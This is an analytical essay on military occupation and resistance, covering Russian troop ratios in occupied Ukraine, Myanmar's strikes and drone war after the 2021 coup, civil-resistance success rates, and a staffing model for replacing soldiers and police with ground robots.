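Vadym Skibitskyi of Ukrainian military intelligence said in March 2025 that Russia had about 620,000 ground troops in occupied territory, including more than 200,000 in assault units, according to LB.ua (2025). He counted another 35,000 members of Rosgvardia, Russia's national guard, who protect the occupation authorities and important sites. The British defence ministry gave a similar estimate of over 30,000, most of them behind the front, according to Ukrinform's *Over 30,000 Russian Guard soldiers currently deployed to Ukraine*.

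No good public figure exists for the number of ordinary police or FSB officers in occupied territory. Russia as a whole has roughly six authorised police posts per 1,000 people, though many are vacant. The table applies the same rate to occupied territory and is also based on a tenth of the troops outside assault units doing guard duty, but both assumptions are guesses.

| Who counts | Total | Per 1,000 residents |
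|---|---|---|
| Rosgvardia | 35,000 | 5.8 |
| With police at Russia's authorised rate | 71,000 | 11.8 |
| With a tenth of the 420,000 other troops | 113,000 | 18.8 |

Even the lowest figure is slightly above the estimate for Xinjiang's police. The middle one is well below the 20 per 1,000 that planners cite, but soldiers pass through nearly every town near the front and can help at any checkpoint, so these figures do not show that surveillance lets Russia hold the territory with 12 people per 1,000.

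Guarding the occupied territory takes far fewer people than fighting for it. The office of the President of Ukraine put Russian losses from January to July 2026 at about 240,000, including the wounded. This estimate comes from Russia's enemy and may be too high. If it is right, Russia loses as many people at the front each month as Rosgvardia has guarding the whole occupied territory. Rosgvardia also has many more people to draw on. It had about 370,000 personnel in 2024, and its director has promised to enlarge it, partly to control occupied areas, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The resistance therefore does Russia more harm by helping Ukraine's army than by tying down guards.

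### Removing the people most likely to resist

By late 2025 Ukraine had registered more than 878,000 people from occupied territory who were living in areas it controlled. Others had gone abroad or to Russia. If the registered group alone had stayed, Russia would have needed about 17,500 more soldiers and police, at a ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents.

The people who left occupied Ukraine were probably harder to govern than the average resident. In a UN survey, only 6 per cent of them said they would go home if the war ended with the occupation still in place. OHCHR believes that most residents who had not taken Russian citizenship had left by December 2025. Many families left because Russian-run schools taught their children to glorify the invasion, and young men left to avoid conscription.

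Russian authorities directly expelled very few of the people who left occupied territory. The UN office documented 104 expelled people, some of whom had to walk across the front line. Many others fled the fighting. But international law also treats it as forcible transfer when an occupier makes conditions so bad that people have no real choice but to leave, and the UN office found that Russian policies had this effect. Ukraine says Russia has taken about 20,000 children from occupied territory or moved them within it.

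Other measures make the departures permanent. The authorities have listed more than 38,000 homes as "potentially abandoned", over 13,700 of them in Mariupol. Owners have 30 days to appear in person with proof, but they must first pass filtration at the airport. A law of December 2025 lets local authorities take such homes without a court decision and lease them to Russian police and civil servants.

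Removing residents also deprives the occupier of workers. Ukrainian officials count more than 21,000 education staff and nearly 14,000 medical staff who have left, along with 5,318 employees of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia brings in settlers and recruits workers from Central Asia to replace some of them. It has also trapped some people it might have let go, including residents of the front-line town of Oleshky and many men of military age.

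### Why no large insurgency formed

Russian troops had crushed open protest within about three months, long before Max existed or the last passport deadline passed, which suggests that surveillance was not the main cause of its end. Guns, phone searches and lists of local activists had been enough. Surveillance has probably done more to shape the resistance that remains, since groups that once met in person now avoid meeting and many people will not risk even displaying a ribbon. However, Ukraine's failed offensive of summer 2023 could have had a similar effect, because people take fewer risks when they expect the occupier to stay.

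Lack of outside access probably hinders armed resistance in occupied Ukraine more than flat terrain does. The southern steppe offers few places to hide, especially from drones with thermal cameras, but insurgents also fought in Iraq, much of which is flat, and Lyall and Wilson found no link between mountains and insurgent success. The Week noted that Ukraine borders six countries besides Russia, but the occupied part touches only Russia, the sea and a heavily mined front line. Ukraine is an outside sponsor with a strong interest in helping, but it cannot easily send weapons in or get fighters out.

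Terror and flight fit the timing better, since detention and torture began in the first weeks and millions of people left in the same year. Who lives in an area also seems to matter. Sabotage is more common in the areas that Russia took in 2022 than in Crimea and the old separatist zone, where some residents welcomed Russia and many opponents left years ago. But Russia has also had longer to build its police and informant networks in those older territories, which may also explain some of the difference.

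Ukraine's army may be the most important reason that no large insurgency has emerged in the occupied territories. In most of the earlier wars, people who wanted to fight the occupier had no army of their own to join. A Ukrainian from Melitopol can leave through Russia and a third country and enlist, and will be better armed than any guerrilla. Someone who stays can do more damage by reporting a depot's location to the army than by shooting at a patrol. The 2022 forecasts mostly assumed that Russia would defeat Ukraine's army. Worsnop (2022), in *What the First Week of Fighting in Ukraine Tells Us*, thought it probably would in all or part of the country. Because Russia did not defeat the army, nobody knows whether an insurgency would have followed.

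If Ukraine's army had collapsed, many of its soldiers might have become guerrillas, as some of Iraq's did after 2003. But Russia would have had hundreds of thousands of troops free to hunt them, and residents who spotted a Russian depot would have had no Ukrainian army to report it to.

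## Strikes, defections and drones in Myanmar

Residents of occupied Ukraine could help a national army that was still fighting nearby, but in Myanmar the national army itself seized power, on 1 February 2021. Its opponents went on strike and marched, and when soldiers shot at them, some took up arms. By the end of 2024 a loose collection of armed groups had driven the army out of much of the country, partly with cheap commercial drones. The army has since won back some of that ground with drones of its own.

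Myanmar is only an analogy for an occupation because its army is a domestic ruler. The army has no home country to withdraw to, so the loss of political will that Mack described is less likely to end the war. Most of its soldiers also share a language and religion with most of the protesters, which should make them more likely to defect than foreign troops. In the borderlands, where ethnic minorities have fought the central government for decades, many people see the army much as they would an occupier.

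### How often unarmed campaigns succeed

The best-known evidence for unarmed resistance is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 armed and unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The unarmed campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the armed ones 26 per cent.

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that more people will join a campaign if they don't have to fight, and that governments find it harder to justify shooting nonviolent protesters. They emphasize defection, when soldiers, police or officials refuse orders or change sides. Soldiers are less afraid of a crowd that is not trying to kill them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), police in Serbia ignored an order to fire on protesters in 2000, and some later said they thought they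 had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd.

Large-scale defection by the security forces multiplied an unarmed campaign's odds of success, relative to failure, by about 46. For a campaign that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of success and a 90 per cent chance of failure, defection would raise the odds from 1:9 to about 5:1, or an 84 per cent chance of success.

The multiplier is much less reliable than it looks. It comes from only 94 campaigns, and soldiers may defect because a campaign is already winning. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation. They also found no significant difference between unarmed and armed campaigns in how often security forces defected. Nearly half of the successful unarmed campaigns won without such defections, which matters for resistance to an occupier whose robots cannot defect. The overall success rate is probably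 too high, because the data leave out movements that the police crushed before anyone noticed them.

One of their case studies, East Timor, was a foreign occupation. Indonesia invaded in 1975 and had largely destroyed the guerrilla resistance by 1980, in a campaign in which nearly a third of the population died. From 1988 the independence movement relied mainly on protest. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and a British film-maker recorded the shooting. The US Congress cut off military training funds the next year. After mass protests in Indonesia brought down President Suharto, his successor allowed a referendum in 1999, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence. The East Timorese won partly because Indonesia needed foreign aid and partly because many Indonesians also wanted to be rid of Suharto. An occupier that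 needed no foreign help would be much less exposed to this kind of pressure.

### Why the success rate has fallen

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found that both kinds of campaign had become less successful:

| Period | Unarmed campaigns that succeeded | Armed campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

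The success rate of unarmed movements had peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s. The website of Chenoweth's research group, the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed about 90 per cent of the time since 2010. It doesn't explain which movements it counts, so the 34 per cent figure is safer to use.

In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns on changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew only 1.3 per cent. Organisers relied more on marches, which are easy to call on social media, and less on strikes, which put more pressure on a government. More than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Organising online also made dissidents easier to monitor.

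By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the security forces, according to Harvard Magazine. Defections have become rarer because governments purge doubtful officers, train troops to resist appeals from protesters, and sometimes bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia. Foreign soldiers are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, and the same would be true of an occupier's soldiers.

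AI surveillance can't have started the decline. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which describes a later version of the dataset, dates its start to 2001, long before police forces could buy reliable face recognition. Surveillance may have made it worse since then, and so may violence against campaigners. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of unarmed campaigns since 2007 have faced lethal force, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006.

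### The strikes of 2021

People in Myanmar had already tried unarmed resistance in 1988, when hundreds of thousands joined a general strike against military rule. Soldiers killed more than 1,000 demonstrators in three days, and hardly any troops defected apart from a few hundred in the air force.

Within two days of the 2021 coup, doctors and nurses began walking out of government hospitals. Teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and civil servants joined them in what became the Civil Disobedience Movement. The opposition estimated that about 400,000 of roughly a million government employees stopped work. On 22 February a general strike closed businesses across the country, and hundreds of thousands of people marched, or millions by some accounts. Chenoweth had found that almost every campaign won if 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, which in Myanmar would be about 1.9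 million people. The marches may have come close to that number.

The strikes closed banks for weeks and stopped trains, and many households refused to pay their electricity bills. By May the authorities had suspended about 125,000 of the country's 430,000 schoolteachers. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18 per cent in the year to September 2021, although the pandemic caused some of that. But the army did not need most of the economy. Natural gas exports brought in more than $1 billion a year and required very few workers. Strikers lost their salaries and often their government housing, and many eventually went back to work.

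Soldiers ended the marches by shooting people. They killed more than 100 on 27 March alone and more than 1,300 by the end of the year, according to the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a monitoring group. In April elected politicians and their allies formed a rival National Unity Government, which soon set up an armed wing, the People's Defence Force. Many of its first recruits had been strikers or protesters.

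The unarmed movement failed by Chenoweth's definition, which requires success within a year of a campaign's peak. Yet it had most of the strengths that Chenoweth found lacking in other recent campaigns. It was huge and diverse, combined marches with strikes, and was largely peaceful for the first weeks. Its failure is only one case, but it fits the 2025 explanation, that security forces no longer defect, better than the 2020 one.

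### Cameras, phones and informers

The army began with a fairly small surveillance system. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2021 that the capital, Naypyidaw, had 335 cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, which the elected government had ordered as part of a "safe city" project. The largest marches, however, were in Yangon and Mandalay. Reuters later reported that the authorities were adding cameras in several more cities and that, before the coup, officials had told phone and internet companies to install equipment for intercepting calls and messages.

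The army blocked Facebook within days of the coup and later cut off mobile internet for most people, which made it harder for protesters to organise but also harder for the army to watch them. Gohdes described the same trade-off in Syria. Many early arrests depended on older methods, such as informers, local officials who knew which households had strikers, and soldiers who searched phones at checkpoints.

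The authorities now check the identity card numbers of bus passengers and hotel guests against a database of wanted people, which also helps them catch men avoiding military service. Nobody has published reliable figures on how many arrests the cameras have led to. As in Kherson, gunfire ended the open protests before surveillance on this scale existed.

Computers are also less useful where the state has no officials left. Resistance groups killed many suspected informers and local administrators, especially in the countryside, which made it dangerous to give names to the army. Some of the victims were probably innocent, and the killings frightened civilians whom both sides were watching.

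### Why so few soldiers changed sides

The opposition counted more than 10,000 defections by soldiers and police in the first two years, most of them by police. The researcher Ye Myo Hein estimated in 2023 that the army had about 150,000 personnel, of whom only about 70,000 were combat troops. The few thousand soldiers who defected were therefore probably 2 or 3 per cent of the army, far short of the collapse that brought down the government in Serbia.

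Soldiers had strong reasons to stay in the army. Many live on bases with their families, whom commanders could punish. Desertion can carry the death penalty, and the army provides its own schools, hospitals and pensions. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers are more afraid to surrender to armed opponents, so the turn to guerrilla war may have discouraged some from defecting. But few had defected even when the protests were peaceful.

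People's refusal to enlist probably hurt the army more than defections did. The dry zone, a mostly Buddhist region in the centre of the country, had long supplied many of the army's recruits, but it rebelled after the coup, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*. Ye Myo Hein estimated that the army had lost at least 21,000 people to deaths, desertions and defections. With 150,000 personnel for about 54 million inhabitants, the army had fewer than 3 soldiers per 1,000 people, not counting police. It scattered many of them among small posts that could not easily help one another.

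### Rebel drones and the offensives of 2023 and 2024

Guerrillas without aircraft or much artillery used to have to get close to a fortified post to attack it. With commercial drones, they can watch the defenders and drop explosives on them from a distance. Rebels in Myanmar had been doing this on a small scale since soon after the coup.

Drones became much more important on 27 October 2023, when three ethnic armies attacked army positions across northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. They took more than 100 posts and several border crossings within weeks. The army's spokesman acknowledged that the attackers were bombing posts with drones and said the army urgently needed protection against them. In January 2024 more than 2,000 soldiers surrendered in the border city of Laukkai. That August the rebels took Lashio, the headquarters of one of the army's regional commands.

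In the west, the Arakan Army, another member of the alliance, has held the town of Mrauk-U since February 2024 (*Myanmar opposition groups report more than 70 killed in military airstrikes*, The Korea Times, 2026). By the end of 2024 it controlled most of Rakhine State. A BBC study that December found that Myanmar's military fully controlled only 21 per cent of the country's territory, while ethnic armies and other resistance groups held 42 per cent.

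These gains had other causes besides drones. The three ethnic armies had thousands of experienced fighters and weapons stockpiled over years, and they caught thinly manned garrisons by surprise. China, which has influence over groups along its border, seems to have tolerated the first offensive because it wanted to shut online fraud centres that the army's local allies protected. Drones probably made the army's posts fall faster and with fewer rebel deaths, but nobody has measured how much of the advance was due to them. Drones achieved less where the rebels had fewer other advantages. When the People's Defence Force sent a group of drones to attack Naypyidaw in April 2024, the army said it had stopped them, and they did little visible damage.

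### How the army recovered

The army began enforcing a conscription law in 2024, with a target of about 60,000 recruits a year. Many young people fled abroad or joined the resistance to avoid it. The conscripts had little training, but they allowed the army to hold ground again.

The army also copied the rebels' use of drones, buying thousands, mostly from China, and forming special units to fly them. It jammed the radio links that rebel drones depend on. China tightened its controls on exports of drones and parts, which made them scarcer and more expensive for the resistance. Both sides had been relying on Chinese factories, but only the army could buy from them openly.

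China's political pressure was probably at least as important. After the fall of Lashio, Beijing seems to have feared that the government would collapse. It closed border crossings and cut off electricity and internet to rebel-held areas. The group that took Lashio signed a ceasefire in January 2025 and handed the city back that April without a battle. Another member of the alliance, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, agreed to a truce in October 2025 after the army retook several of its towns with heavy air support. Lyall and Wilson found that insurgents with both a foreign sanctuary and an outside sponsor did much better than others, but China, which controlled access to the outside world for the rebels in northern Shan State, turned against them.

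### The war in late 2026

The army held elections between December 2025 and January 2026, but there was no voting in many areas outside its control. Its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, became president, and fighting has intensified since his government took office in April. The resistance still holds more than a third of the country, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). This is lower than the BBC's 42 per cent, but the two figures probably rest on different methods, so the difference is weak evidence of how much ground the army has regained.

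Morgan Michaels of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told The Straits Times that the army is concentrating on three opponents: the Arakan Army in the west, the Kachin Independence Army in the north and the Karen National Union along the Thai border. The army is trying to cut their supply routes and seize the sites that bring in their money.

Both sides have made gains. In November, state media reported that the army had captured a regional headquarters of the National Unity Government and ten other bases in the south. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim, but the resistance had not disputed it, according to Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*. Kachin-led forces took three army outposts near the northern town of Momeik on 19 November, and the army responded with days of bombing, according to the Burmese news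 organisation DVB (2026).

Near the Thai border, the army sent attack drones against resistance forces after heavy infantry losses, resistance officials said in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). Thailand had also complained about stray artillery shells. If the officials are right, the army was replacing infantry and artillery with drones because of these losses and complaints.

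Rebel drones now threaten the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) predicts that any effect will appear as abandoned outposts rather than fewer air strikes. The newsletter relies on public reports and has little confidence in individual claims of damage, but its general point is sound because the jets that bomb towns fly from bases that rebels can seldom reach.

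The Korea Times reported that air strikes killed more than 70 people on 26 and 28 November, a week after the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority in 2017. One strike hit a school and monastery compound in the central region of Magway. The army told state media that no civilians were harmed and that a civilian informer had reported rebels gathering there. The National Unity Government said the strike killed nine resistance fighters and about 20 civilians. If its figures are correct, the informer was right that rebels were there, but about two-thirds of the dead were civilians.

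The UN estimates that at least 100,000 people have died since the coup. Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that the army wants to force armed groups into talks on its own terms and to punish people in areas it does not control. Its strategy therefore depends partly on indiscriminate violence, although it has more surveillance than in 2021.

### When cheap drones favour the weaker side

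Drones give guerrillas a cheap way to destroy expensive equipment. Small Wars Journal's *Guerrillas With FPV Drones* (2026) argues that they could greatly strengthen insurgents such as Kurdish groups fighting Iran, but its evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, a state with its own arms industry and billions of dollars in foreign aid. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* is more cautious and sets out the factors that would determine the winner without predicting one. Myanmar provides evidence on some of these factors.

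How much the state gains from having more drones than the rebels depends on how quickly the benefit of extra drones declines. Suppose the military effect of n drones is proportional to nᵃ, and the state has 100 times as many as the rebels. Its drones then have 100 times the effect if a is 1, 10 times if a is 0.5, and only about 2.5 times if a is 0.2. Nobody has measured a, but the lower it is, the more a poor group gains from its first few drones.

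A government's airfields, offices and outposts are in plain view, while guerrillas can hide. This favoured the rebels in Myanmar until they captured towns and had their own hospitals, offices and supply routes, which the army could bomb. Insurgents who only want to make an occupation expensive can avoid this problem for longer than insurgents who want to govern.

Access to parts and countermeasures helped Myanmar's army more than its opponents. A similar contest is at an earlier stage in Colombia, where armed groups have used modified commercial drones since 2024 to attack police stations and military positions, leaving hundreds of soldiers and police dead or injured, according to Global Voices (2026). In 2025 the government began building a national "anti-drone shield" to detect drones and block their signals. The armed groups don't need to hold a front line, so they can wait for a gap in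 the shield, but the government can buy equipment they cannot.

Surveillance drones probably favour the state, because it has more to gain from watching roads and borders and can store and analyse far more video. But insurgents can also use technology to control civilians. Global Voices reports that Colombian armed groups have taken over neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and used them to accuse community leaders of helping the government or a rival group. Some of those accusations are linked to killings. As with phones in Iraq and Africa, the same network can help either side, depending on who can punish people for what they say.

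These cases so far provide little evidence about AI. The Colombian drones don't use it, and human pilots flew most of the drones in Myanmar's offensives. Software that steers a drone without a radio link would make jamming less useful, and rebels may be able to obtain it from public sources. But according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, publicly available models may perform badly in combat without specialised training data, which armies keep to themselves. AI might be easier for unarmed movements to use, because errors matter less when software only gives advice. Chenoweth's group is studying whether AI could help such movements identify business leaders and officials who might abandon a government, according to Harvard Magazine.

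## Robots in place of soldiers and police

Drones helped both sides in Myanmar strike from a distance, but the army still needed conscripts to hold the ground it retook. An occupier would want robots to hold ground instead. Ukraine's army now uses thousands of ground robots at the front, and Chinese police forces have put a much smaller number on city streets. Both settings differ from an occupation, where robots would work among civilians, some of them hostile. Ukraine's robots face a well-armed enemy but meet few civilians, and the crowds around Chinese police robots have no wish to attack them.

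### Ground robots in Ukraine

Most of Ukraine's ground robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that soldiers drive by video feed from several kilometres away. Attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for trucks, so robots carry supplies forward, usually 200 to 300 kilograms at a time, and bring wounded soldiers back. Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 of them in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The defence ministry ordered more than 22,000 in roughly the first half of 2026, by its own figures in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). The government's target for the year is 50,000.

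Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly total doubled about every four and a half months, though some of the growth may reflect fuller records, because units earn points towards new equipment for each mission they log. Few of the missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, a heavy user of the robots, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*.

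Ukraine has announced its first successful attack without infantry several times. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* reported that a National Guard brigade used dozens of machines to destroy Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said its robots had retaken positions that had withstood two earlier assaults. Hubina's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reports that the Russians in a wrecked dugout surrendered when another explosive robot approached. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that machines alone had taken a position and prisoners for the first time in the war, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*.

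Claims that a particular robot attack was the "first" deserve little weight, but robot attacks have become more common. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones killed a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings near Dobropillya. Larger attacks may be harder to carry out. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that pro-Russian channels say Russian drones stopped 28 robots near Lyman in late October, but that neither the number nor the outcome is confirmed.

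In an episode closer to an occupier's guard duty, a single robot with a heavy machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in 2025 (Kirichenko 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Al Bayan's *جندي لا ينزف يصد هجمات روسيا منفرداً لمدة 45 يوماً* reports its commander as saying that such positions normally took four to six soldiers, and that the robot left every two days for about four hours of maintenance. Aerial drones watched the area, an operator controlled the robot from up to 10 kilometres away, and a crew serviced it 4 kilometres behind the line. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from the unit that ran it.

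Ukraine publishes no overall loss rate for its ground robots. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day, according to War on the Rocks. The army also lost six robots trying to rescue one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back alive. Figures for Russian losses conflict. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The higher figure may include robots that Russia repaired, or count the same robot more than once.

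### Police robots in China and elsewhere

SUPCON Information, a local company, has deployed 15 driverless traffic robots in Hangzhou, in eastern China, since May 2026. The robots use cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets and drivers who stop over the line, then give a spoken warning. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. they move between set positions at junctions while police monitor them from a central platform. They carry no guns and have no power of arrest, according to The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

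SUPCON says helmetless riding and stop-line violations fell by more than 40 per cent, a claim Reuters could not verify. The city's traffic police say the traffic robots reduced the pressure on officers by 30 to 50 per cent, but only at main junctions during peak hours, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). Nearly 50 of these robots work in about eight cities, and SUPCON expects almost 200 by the end of 2026.

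Other Chinese cities use robots mainly alongside officers. Police in Chengdu have patrolled with a mixed team of wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots since June 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). The Bantian area has opened a robot police station with drones and patrol cars, and the authorities say the machines will assist officers, not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force* (2026). China also plans to use humanoids at posts on its border with Vietnam, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай използва AI роботи за управление на трафика и пешеходното движение*.

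In 2023, New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. Officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months. Drones have been more useful. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have flown them to emergency calls ahead of patrol cars, and sometimes the video shows that no officer needs to go.

### How many robots factories make, and at what price

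Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Some of the gap is due to differing definitions, since some counts include robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels.

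Most humanoid robots do work unlike policing. In a count by the firm Counterpoint, about a third went into entertainment, 27 per cent into research and producing training data, and 12.8 per cent into manufacturing, according to El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 per cent as industrial or commercial, a category that could include robots that greet shop visitors.

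Robot prices have fallen to the level of a car or less. The Chinese company Unitree advertised one humanoid from $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller one from $5,900 in 2025. Its four-legged robots start at under $3,000, while Spot, an American model, has cost about $75,000. About 34,000 four-legged robots were sold worldwide in 2024, by one industry estimate. The cheapest models are not built for police or military work, so a robot that could stand guard outdoors for years would probably cost far more.

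### Which of an occupier's tasks machines can do

| Task | What machines do in 2026 | Example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a site | With a remote operator | The 45-day position in Ukraine; the Israeli turret at Hebron |
| Patrol | Alone on set routes in calm cities; with a remote operator under fire | Officers often walk beside the robots |
| Checkpoints | Alone for checking identity; not shown for searching people or cars | Face recognition in Xinjiang and Hebron |
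| House searches | With a remote operator for looking inside; not shown for a full search | Police send in camera robots before officers enter |
| Arrest | With a remote operator if the person surrenders; not shown if they resist | Russian soldiers who surrendered to robots |
| Questioning | Not shown for prisoners | Chatbots can hold interviews, but no army is known to rely on them |
| Running services | Alone for small parts, such as directing traffic | Not shown for a hospital or a tax office |
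| Supplying outposts | With a remote operator, on a large scale | More than 31,000 missions in Ukraine in October 2026, mostly supply |

"Not shown" means only that no good public example exists. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that, according to Ukraine's defence minister, more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered thanks to unmanned systems in a single winter. But those soldiers expected to die if they refused, and a robot that could only shoot people or let them go would be poorly suited to arresting a suspect in a crowded market.

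Machines are best at watching and carrying and worst at searching and questioning, which soldiers rely on to identify insurgents. Ukraine's commanders largely avoid this problem because they can treat anyone moving in a Russian position as an enemy. They have also refused to automate the choice of targets, partly because civilians still live in some areas, according to TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026).

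### The people behind the machines

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots protect soldiers but do not drastically reduce the number an army needs, because operators still drive most of the robots remotely. Each additional drone generally requires another operator, according to War on the Rocks, which also quotes one company head's estimate that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

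Robots also need people to repair them. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions that fix many machines within hours. According to the Modern War Institute, US bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan often had to ship broken robots back to Massachusetts. An occupier far from home would have to bring its own spare parts and technicians or train local technicians.

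Operators also need a working signal. They switch between radio, satellite links and fibre-optic cable, and Russia has been jamming the satellite frequencies since mid-2026. Few insurgents could jam satellite links without an outside sponsor, but they could attack relay masts, charging stations and depots, which the occupier would then have to guard.

### Reworking the estimate for 30 million people

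The earlier calculation gave 600,000 soldiers and police for a country of 30 million, at 20 per 1,000. Replacing some of them with robots requires several assumptions, most of them guesses:

- Half of the force guards sites, watches checkpoints or patrols, and robots take over all of this work.
- Keeping one person on duty day and night takes five people, so those 300,000 people fill 60,000 posts.
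- Each post needs two robots, one on duty and one charging or under repair.
- A robot costs $50,000 and lasts two years, and insurgents destroy one per post each year.
- Every 120 posts share a depot with 12 technicians and 40 guards, who also protect its power and communications.

The number of people the occupier needs is then

people = 600,000 × (1 − s) + 600,000 × s / k + 52,000 × s

where s is now the share of the force's work that robots take over and k is the number of posts one operator can watch at once. The last term covers the depots.

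| Share of work done by robots | Posts per operator | People needed | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 600,000 | 20.0 |
| Half | 1 | 626,000 | 20.9 |
| Half | 5 | 386,000 | 12.9 |
| Half | 20 | 341,000 | 11.4 |
| Nine-tenths | 1 | 647,000 | 21.6 |
| Nine-tenths | 20 | 134,000 | 4.5 |

If every post needs its own operator, replacing soldiers and police with robots doesn't reduce the number of people needed. Most of the reduction comes from raising the number of posts per operator from one to about five. Beyond that, staffing depends mainly on how much of the work machines can do.

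The price of the robots matters much less. Replacing 120,000 a year would cost the occupier $6 billion, and doubling the price would add only another $6 billion. At 20 posts per operator, the occupier would need 259,000 fewer people, which would save about $52 billion a year at $200,000 each. The assumed losses of 60,000 robots a year are high, since insurgents in Iraq carried out about 34,000 recorded attacks a year and many did little damage. If the occupier lost robots as fast as the Ukrainian brigade did for every 4,000 members of the original force, it would lose 110,000 to 274,000 a year, at a cost of up to $14 billion.

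Remote control can help even if each operator covers only one post, because operators can work from their own country. The occupier would then keep 326,000 people in the territory, or 978,000 in all with the rotation Quinlivan assumed. Adding 300,000 operators at home brings the total to about 1.28 million, compared with 1.8 million without robots. The operators would be cheaper than deployed soldiers, and insurgents could not easily kill them.

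The most doubtful assumption is that a robot can fully replace a guard or a patrol. In northern Iraq, the 101st Airborne got tips because its soldiers walked the streets and met residents. An occupier that replaced such patrols with machines might save troops but know less about who was attacking it.

### How quickly the limits are moving

Each operator could soon guard more posts. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. A quiet building needs little attention until something moves, and the Hangzhou robots already work without drivers. In Urumqi in 2016, each staff member had hundreds of cameras to watch. Insurgents could respond by attacking many posts at once, so the occupier would need enough operators to handle the worst night of attacks.

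In *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting*, Hurst (2016) expected sentry guns and drones to reduce the number of people needed to defend a base, with a commander in a control room deciding when to use force. Ten years later the equipment exists, but armies have not shown that one control room can run it across a whole country.

Robots are further behind at manual work. Vision of Humanity cites Stanford researchers who say AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. Counterpoint expects industrial and service uses of humanoids to overtake entertainment and research within five years, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to improve the robots' manual skills.

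RAND's April 2026 commentary predicted that ground robots would do more in support than in infantry combat "for the foreseeable future." Monthly robot missions in Ukraine have nearly tripled since then, but the great majority are still supply runs, so the forecast has held so far. Ukraine's defence minister wants robots to carry all front-line supplies, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), but he has set no public date.

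Production is unlikely to limit the number of robots for long. Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments to rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million by 2030. At the 2030 rate, factories could build the 120,000 robots in this estimate in about three months, although few of today's humanoids could stand guard outdoors.

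## Whether resistance would still deter an AI-dominant power

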